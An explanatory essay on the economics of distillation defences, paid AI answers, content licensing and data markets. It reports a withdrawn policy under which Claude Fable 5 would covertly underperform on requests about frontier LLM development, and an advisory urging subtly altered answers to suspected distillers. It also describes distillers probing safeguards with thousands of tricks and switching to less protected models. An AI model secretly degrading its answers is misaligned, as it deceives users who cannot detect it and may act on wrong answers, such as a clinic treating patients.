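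Charging for blocked requests matters because testing 12,000 tricks costs little if the seller charges only for those that work. But honest buyers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. A company that sends a million honest requests could pay for up to 1,000 that are blocked. Anthropic measures the false-alarm rate itself and now earns a little money from each mistaken block.

The first measure also causes problems for honest buyers. Developers have to change the many programs that shorten or rewrite a long conversation as it goes along. They can discard the reasoning instead, but that can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which the buyer pays for. On four of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. That spares existing customers but presumably makes their accounts more attractive to thieves. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos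 5.2, the check applies to all accounts.

The 90 to 99 percent figure is a claim by Anthropic, which sells the product and describes the evidence as early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so measured extraction would also fall if distillers had learned to hide better. The count would also exclude transcripts that a rival bought from a reseller.

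A large cut may also leave rivals plenty to learn from. If exchanges had fallen in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would have reduced Alibaba's 151 million to about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report combined. Anthropic wrote in September that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A better test of the defences would be whether rivals' next models improve more slowly, but many other things affect that.

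### A distiller is also a paying customer

Refusing distillers costs the seller money. Anthropic said publicly in October that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning them away, on trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million. 许 reports Anthropic's admission that the industry's incentives often discourage companies from acting against distillers. Defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing is easier.

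Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies sell similar models, and a distiller will spend $10 million on answers from whoever accepts its business. The resulting copy will cost each seller $8 million in lost customers. If both sell, they share the $10 million equally. One seller's profit or loss is then:

| | The other refuses | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −$8 million |
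| Sell | +$2 million | −$3 million |

Selling is better whatever the other company does, so both sell and each loses $3 million. If the copy would cost each of them $30 million instead, a company would refuse to sell if it expected its rival to refuse, but it would still sell if it expected its rival to sell, because it would suffer the damage anyway.

There is some evidence that distillers switch sellers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu abandoned Claude Fable because of its safeguards on cybersecurity questions, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic has therefore urged other developers, and the platforms that resell their models, to build defences too. The three hospitals would avoid this problem if they owned one model together. If each sold its own, the clinic could copy whichever was least protected,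 so no hospital would gain much from strict safeguards unless the others had them too.

Some distillers, however, are bad customers. When a reseller uses a stolen card or API key, someone else pays for the usage. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. Because fixed fees make copying cheap, the agencies advise sellers to compare each account's usage with the fees they receive for it.

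### Answers weakened without the buyer's knowledge

A seller can also keep a suspected copier as a paying customer but give it worse answers. Anthropic wrote in the document published with Claude Fable 5 that the model would recognise requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and become less effective on them without telling the user. Buyers can react badly to such a policy, and researchers objected strongly to this one in June 2026. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its new policy. Anthropic now sends flagged requests visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and gives API customers a reason for any refusal.

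The policy was aimed at people developing advanced language models, whether or not they were copying Claude, but it matters for paid answers too. A customer who had chosen and paid for Fable 5 could have received deliberately weakened help without being able to tell. Buyers were entitled to complain even if this happened rarely. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users. The 12,000-trick experiment suggests that Anthropic was right about probing.

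Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, a practice close to what Anthropic had just apologised for. In the laboratory tests, deliberate errors harmed honest buyers more than copiers, and that seems even more likely outside the laboratory. The same advisory describes distillers with elaborate systems for detecting altered answers. A small clinic has no such system, so if a seller mistakenly suspected it of distilling, the clinic might act on a wrong answer about a patient.

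Some customers didn't get answers from the company they had chosen. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Buyers usually fear that a seller will substitute something cheaper, but some of these customers may have received better answers than they paid for. However, their questions contained passwords, internal company documents and, in one case, surveillance footage of a named target, all sent to a foreign company without their knowledge. Anthropic could describe these requests because, like any ordinary seller of answers, it can read what its customers send.

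### Paying the people whose content is used

Conversations with AI models are now bought and sold. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded their users. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts itself. The people who wrote the questions receive none of the money, which goes to whoever keeps the recordings.

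Website owners have a stronger position because they can refuse to serve a page. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, announced a system called pay per crawl. It lets website owners charge AI companies for the use of crawlers, which are programs that download web pages. An owner can give a crawler free access, block it or charge a single sitewide price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the price and the rarely used web error code 402, "Payment Required". It can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay and receive the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so that nobody else can run up charges to their operators.

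Cloudflare launched its system for charging AI crawlers as a private trial and let website owners set the prices. The announcement therefore showed that charging was technically possible, but not that AI companies would pay. The system also depends on identifying crawlers whose operators may want to hide them. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round blocks, which Perplexity disputed.

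Pay per crawl charges an AI company for each page it downloads, whatever it does with the page afterwards. If a medical publisher charges 0.2 cents per page and has 50,000 pages, an AI company can copy the whole site for $100 and use it to answer millions of questions. The hospitals have the same problem when they sell 21 exact predictions from a simple model, because the buyer can use those predictions to copy the model. Pay per crawl should work better for a news site, where the crawler has to come back every day, than for an archive that never changes.

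Other schemes try to pay for each use. In August 2025, Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription with 80% of the revenue going to publishers. The company promised to count readers' visits, citations in answers and tasks that its AI agent completed with a publisher's pages, and it set aside an initial $42.5 million. With $4 per subscriber going to publishers each month, it would take about 885,000 subscribers a full year to produce that sum. The size of the fund therefore reflects what Perplexity was willing to promise and is not evidence of what readers would pay or publishers received.

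ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, offered publishers half its revenue, divided according to an estimate of how much each source contributed to an answer. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace with payment by use. A group of publishers and web companies had already proposed a standard, Really Simple Licensing, that lets a site state a price per crawl or per answer in machine-readable form, though it doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

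Payment by use reflects the value of content better than payment by download, but it needs a trustworthy count. A publisher can see when a crawler visits but not how often a model uses a stored page, so it has to rely on the AI company's figures, as a buyer of answers does for the count of hidden tokens. Citations are easier to check, but they don't cover what a model learned from a page in training and repeats without naming the source. A publisher that doesn't trust the count may prefer a fixed fee for its whole archive.

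## Economic models and market surveys on openness, privacy and concentration

A publisher that sells its archive to one AI company for a fixed fee can still sell it to all the others, because no buyer uses it up. Economists disagree about whether markets spread data too little or too much. Some of their models focus on the waste when a company keeps useful data to itself, and others on what one person's data reveal about other people, who have no say in the sale.

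### The case for wide sharing

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model an economy in which many firms each make a different product. A firm's output depends on its data D and its labour L:

output = D^η × L.

The exponent η measures how strongly a firm's output depends on data. In the main example it is 0.06, so a firm that triples its data gets about 7% more output from the same workers. The gain is modest for one firm, but every firm can have it at once because they can all learn from the same data.

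Firms in the model sell less data than would be best for everyone. A firm that sells data to its rivals earns money but raises the chance that one of them will replace it. If that happened, its shareholders would lose their investment, while consumers would lose much less because the new firm would go on making the product. Firms also use all the data they hold on their own customers, whatever the customers would prefer.

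Customers who owned the data would weigh the price against their privacy and would not mind which firm survived. In *Consumers should own their data*, an essay on the model, Jones and Tonetti give the example of Tesla drivers selling their driving data to both Tesla and its competitors. The drivers would pay more for their cars, but the fees for their data could make up for it.

In many economic models, who owned the data at the start would not matter, because consumers and firms could bargain. Tesla, for example, could pay its drivers not to sell their data to anyone else. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers can't commit to selling to only one firm, and that firms can't commit to leaving data unused. They accept that without such assumptions, ownership might make no difference.

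The table gives the results of their main numerical example. The last column shows how well off people are, as a percentage of what an ideal planner could achieve.

| Arrangement | Data shared with other firms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| The law forbids data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

Firms share about 27% as much data as consumers would. The American Economic Association's *Open access* (2020), a summary of the published article, gives a figure of 25%. When Jones and Tonetti varied the strength of privacy concerns and the threat from rivals, consumer ownership usually did better than firm ownership and was never as much as 1% worse.

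In a model economy of roughly 90,000 firms, where each firm finds every other firm's data equally useful, banning data sales roughly halves consumption because each firm is left with only its own data. The size of the loss depends heavily on the number of firms. By the same formula, three similar hospitals that stopped pooling their records would lose about 6% of their output.

Jones and Tonetti warn that the example is not a formal calibration and might suit a single industry, such as radiology, better than a whole economy. They chose η by guessing that data account for about 5% of national income. They also looked at image recognition, where doubling the training images cut errors by 5–6% on average, but they had no way to convert fewer errors into higher output. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how the paper defines data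 and rivalry. The table is therefore better evidence of the effects' direction than of their size.

The model also leaves out some harmful uses of data, such as charging a customer more or denying insurance to people who are likely to fall ill.

### When one person's data reveal another's

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, argue that people sell too much data, and too cheaply. Two sisters with exactly the same risk of heart disease can illustrate their model. Knowing one sister's risk perfectly is worth $100 to a company, but she would need $150 to make up for the loss of privacy. Each sister has a test result that measures the risk with some error. One result removes half of the company's uncertainty about both sisters, and the two results together remove two-thirds.

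| Results sold | Harm to each sister | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| One | $75 | $100 |
| Both | $100 | $133 |

If the first sister sells, the second loses $75 worth of privacy whatever she does. She loses only another $25 worth by selling her own result, so she will accept $25 for it. The first sister reasons the same way if she expects the second to sell. The company pays $50 for both results, and each sister receives $25 for a loss of $100. The company gains $83 and the sisters lose $150 between them, so the sale does more harm than good. If the sisters were unrelated, each would want $75 for a result worth $50 to the company, and neither would sell.

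At $25 each, the sisters could also both refuse, since neither would want to be the only seller. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company gets the outcome it prefers. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) describes how a buyer can guarantee that outcome by approaching people in turn. The company offers the first sister $75, enough for her to accept whatever her sister does, and then offers the other sister $25, so it still pays only $100 for information worth $133.

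Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a data market works well if the people who value their privacy more than companies value their data have data that is uncorrelated with anyone else's. Otherwise the market can be worse than having no data market, even when the correlations are weak. Competition between companies doesn't reliably help. It may raise the price of data by splitting people between two platforms, but they then lose the benefits of all using the same one.

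Low prices are poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey in which most MIT students were willing to give up the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. The students were selling their friends' privacy, so we can infer little about how much they valued their own.

### Why the price falls as the crowd grows

Bergemann and colleagues study an intermediary that buys data from shoppers and sells them to a shop, which uses them to set prices. Let G be the fraction of the variation in what shoppers would pay that the data explain. The intermediary pays each shopper

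⅜ × (G with everyone's data − G with everyone's data but hers),

and charges the shop ¼ × G per shopper. Suppose 1,000 shoppers' data explain 80% of the variation and 999 shoppers' data explain 79.9%. In the model's units, the intermediary collects 0.2 per shopper and pays each one about 0.0004.

As the number of shoppers grows, the payment to each falls towards zero and the total paid stays below a fixed limit. The intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of shoppers. This gives large data collectors an advantage over small ones.

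The result requires the intermediary to remove people's names, so that the shop learns about overall demand but not about any one person. With names attached, each person has something unique to sell, and the payment does not fall to zero. The intermediary earns more by removing the names because anonymous data are much cheaper to buy. Anonymity protects the shoppers from personalised prices but leaves them with almost no pay. In the same way, a buyer might offer each of ten thousand similar heart-failure patients very little for an anonymous record, even if the records together made a valuable model.

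Markets can also lead to too little data sharing. Suppose everyone in a town misjudges the benefit of a therapy in the same way. Nobody can detect the mistake from their own experience, but combining everyone's records would reveal it. Bergemann and colleagues show that in such cases sharing can help everybody, yet no intermediary can profit from arranging it.

The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore partly about what buyers do with the data. In their model, data improve products, while in Bergemann and colleagues' model the shop also uses data to charge people more. Buyers could use the hospitals' readmission model in either way. A clinic would use its predictions to decide whom to visit, but an insurer might use them to decide whom to turn away.

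### When competitors gain by sharing predictions

Competitors can learn from each other without exchanging data. In *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024) study when two rival firms would both agree to share only their models' predictions.

Suppose two lenders assess the same 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. Lender A judges 90% of applicants correctly and Lender B 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good loan earns $1,000. If both offer an applicant a loan, each has an equal chance of getting the business. The paper's formulas give these profits:

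| Loss on a bad loan | A, no sharing | B, no sharing | Each, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $212,500 | $162,500 | $200,000 |
| $2,500 | $143,125 | $55,625 | $181,875 |

When a bad loan costs $1,000, lender A refuses to share. If it shared, both lenders would follow A's more accurate judgement, and A would lose its advantage. When a bad loan costs $2,500, both lenders gain by sharing and lending only to applicants they both approve.

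In the first case B gains $37,500 from sharing and A loses $12,500, so B could pay A to agree. Gafni and colleagues leave such payments to future work, but a market in predictions would make this kind of trade possible.

The lenders could also compare only their predictions on past loans. If those were nearly identical, B might do better to stop lending, which would leave A with all the customers. In other cases it is best to share only current predictions. For instance, one firm might know which gene contributes to a disease, while another knows which patients have been exposed to the environmental trigger.

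Gafni and colleagues tested the idea on real loans from LendingClub, an American lending company, by giving two simulated firms different details about the borrowers. As they raised the cost of a bad loan, the best agreement varied among sharing everything, sharing only past predictions and sharing nothing. Sharing all predictions earned about as much as pooling the raw data. This is encouraging for keeping records private, but it comes from one dataset and two simulated firms.

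Hospitals in different towns should find it easier to agree than lenders do. A hospital that predicts a readmission correctly takes no patients away from the others, so a more accurate hospital loses little by helping a less accurate one.

### What buyers pay, and what owners withhold

There is much less market data than theory. Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2021), in *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, surveyed products on sale at online data marketplaces. The median price was about $1,400 a month for a subscription to regularly updated data and about $2,200 for a one-off purchase. Data on telecommunications, manufacturing, cars and gaming were the most expensive. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many buyers paid in full or what discounts others got.

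AI companies have paid far more for large collections of text. Reddit disclosed in 2024, as it prepared to go public, that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year under a 2025 agreement. Most of these payments are for access to a whole collection, whereas pay-by-use schemes charge for each page or answer.

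Publicly reported sums probably overstate the usual price, because reporters mostly cover large deals. Some deals also include more than training data. The News Corp agreement lets OpenAI display News Corp's journalism in answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $250 million is for training.

Many website owners have responded to AI by closing their sites to crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within about a year, owners had put more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%. About 45% of C4 was restricted when websites' terms of service were counted.

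These figures don't measure the effects of the refusals. Sites use a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it, and companies that copied a page earlier may still have the copy. The restrictions also apply to many academics and non-profit groups, who are less able than a large company to buy a licence.

### Whether licences favour the largest buyers

A fixed fee is easier to bear for a company with many customers. A $50 million annual licence costs an AI company 50 cents per customer if it has 100 million customers, and $50 per customer if it has one million. A publisher could offer the smaller company a lower price, since supplying another copy costs almost nothing. But it would need to stop large buyers from getting the same price, and negotiating with many small companies takes time.

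Licensing may also favour large sellers, because an AI company can get millions of articles through one contract with News Corp but would need thousands of contracts to buy as many from individual bloggers. Size is an advantage in Jones and Tonetti's model too, where all the firms have an incentive to merge into one to combine their data.

These are good reasons to expect concentration, but they do not show that licences have caused it. Large AI companies also have more computing power and more staff, and they might have pulled ahead even if all text were free. A proper test would compare what large and small companies paid for the same collection, but most contracts are secret.

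The market records fit parts of both kinds of model. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that companies were sharing too little data, partly for "fear of losing a competitive edge" (quoted in Gafni and colleagues). That matches Jones and Tonetti's account of why firms hoard data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas catalogued AI data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most paid nothing to the people who created the material. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect low pay, but much of it is more simply explained by websites' terms, which often let the owner license what users write, so a buyer has no need to pay the users.

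The records are insufficient to determine which problem is larger. Nobody has measured the share of their useful data that firms sell to rivals, so there is no real figure to compare with the model's 13%. The harm to people whose relatives or neighbours sold data is even harder to observe, because most of these people never find out.

### Open datasets and data coalitions

The simplest way to stop hoarding is to publish the data. Jones and Tonetti point out how much economists gain from public access to American household surveys and national accounts. Open data also give small companies the same access as large ones, and a free public model gives them equal access to predictions. But somebody has to pay for collecting the data, and publication removes whatever privacy protection the people in them had.

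Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, object that open data also let the most powerful companies gather and exploit information easily. They are just as critical of locking data away. They write that the largest collections of breast-cancer images contain 3 to 5 million, while hospitals and laboratories hold many billions but have not found a way to pool them without compromising patients' privacy.

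They propose data coalitions, which would act for many people in deciding who may use their data and on what terms. They reject the individual ownership that Jones and Tonetti favour because "if anyone has absolute control over 'their own' data, no one does." Someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company, for example, may learn about her ancestry but also exposes information about relatives who would rather keep it private. The same sample could help researchers treat a disease or help insurers avoid people likely to get it.

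A coalition would solve the two sisters' problem. It would want at least $200 for both results, which are worth only $133 to the company, so the sisters would not sell. If each sister valued her privacy at $90 instead of $150, the harm would be $60 each and a sale would be worthwhile. They would get $15 each if they sold separately, but as a coalition they could insist on at least $120 in total.

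This works only if both sisters join the same coalition. If they joined different ones, each coalition could undercut the other, as the sisters did. Henderson and Prewitt therefore want a law to regulate how coalitions deal with each other, and they admit that coalitions have struggled to gain momentum without one. A coalition also has to stop its members from selling copies on their own. Henderson and Prewitt accept that it can't prevent copying, but hope it could make unauthorised copies hard to authenticate, so that buyers would not trust them.

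Authors in the United States have shown that collective action can produce payments. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated books. Few of those authors could have afforded to sue alone. However, the settlement paid for past piracy and did not set a price for future use. The authors also relied on copyright law, which gives patients no comparable claim to a share of the revenue from a model built on their records.

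### Keeping control after sharing

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants owners to keep control over their data after an AI system has trained on them. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) calls this attribution-based control. Owners would choose which predictions their data support, and users would choose which sources contribute to their answers. For example, hospitals could let a clinic use what a model learned from their records but refuse an insurer. Owners would also earn money each time their data were useful, as musicians earn royalties.

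The proposal would keep each source's contribution in a separate part of the model, as FlexOlmo does, and protect the data with cryptography and trusted hardware. It asks the US government to fund a programme like the one that led to the internet. The defence research agency DARPA would build a working system, the National Science Foundation would subsidise early users, and the standards institute NIST would write the technical rules. IFP argues that AI companies won't do this themselves because each benefits from keeping its own data exclusive.

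IFP estimates that the largest AI models have been trained on a few hundred terabytes of data, while the world has stored about 180 zettabytes. That is closer to a billion times as much than to the million times in the title of IFP's article. But the comparison is a poor guide to how much AI could gain, because it counts bytes. An hour of security-camera video can take up more space than thousands of patients' typed notes and still be useless for training a medical model.

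The proposal also understates how much privacy technology slows models, comparing the slowdown to that of an ordinary secure web connection. This comparison is roughly fair for the best results with trusted hardware, which slowed models by only a few per cent, but full encryption made even a small language model about 30,000 times slower.

Attribution-based control would also fail to protect people whose data resemble somebody else's. If one of the two sisters withdrew her test result, the company could still predict her risk from the other's. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary remove whatever each seller's data reveal about people who have not agreed to sell. The intermediary would need to see the data of those who refused as well as those who agreed. If the sisters had identical risks and one refused, the other would have nothing useful left to sell.

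### The European Data Act

The European Union has gone furthest in giving users legal rights over data. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, covers connected products such as cars, farm machines and fitness trackers. A manufacturer can no longer keep the data from a product to itself just because it built the product. Users can obtain the data and have the manufacturer pass them to another company, though the manufacturer can charge that company reasonable compensation.

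This resembles the consumer ownership that Jones and Tonetti recommend, except that a company receiving data under the act may not use them to develop a competing product. A driver could send her car's data to an independent garage or an insurer, but a rival carmaker could not use them to build a better car, even though such use was the main benefit in Jones and Tonetti's Tesla example. The restriction preserves manufacturers' incentive to invest in collecting data, but it also prevents some of the competition that sharing could bring.

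The act also bars the largest digital platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers, from receiving data this way. That should help smaller companies, but it also removes some of the buyers most able to pay.

Henderson and Prewitt criticise an earlier European law, the Data Governance Act, for treating data intermediaries as marketplaces instead of giving them a duty to act in their members' interests. A similar objection applies to the Data Act, because it leaves each user to decide whether to share data, even when that affects other people. For example, drivers who send their records to an insurer help it predict the risks of similar drivers who chose not to.
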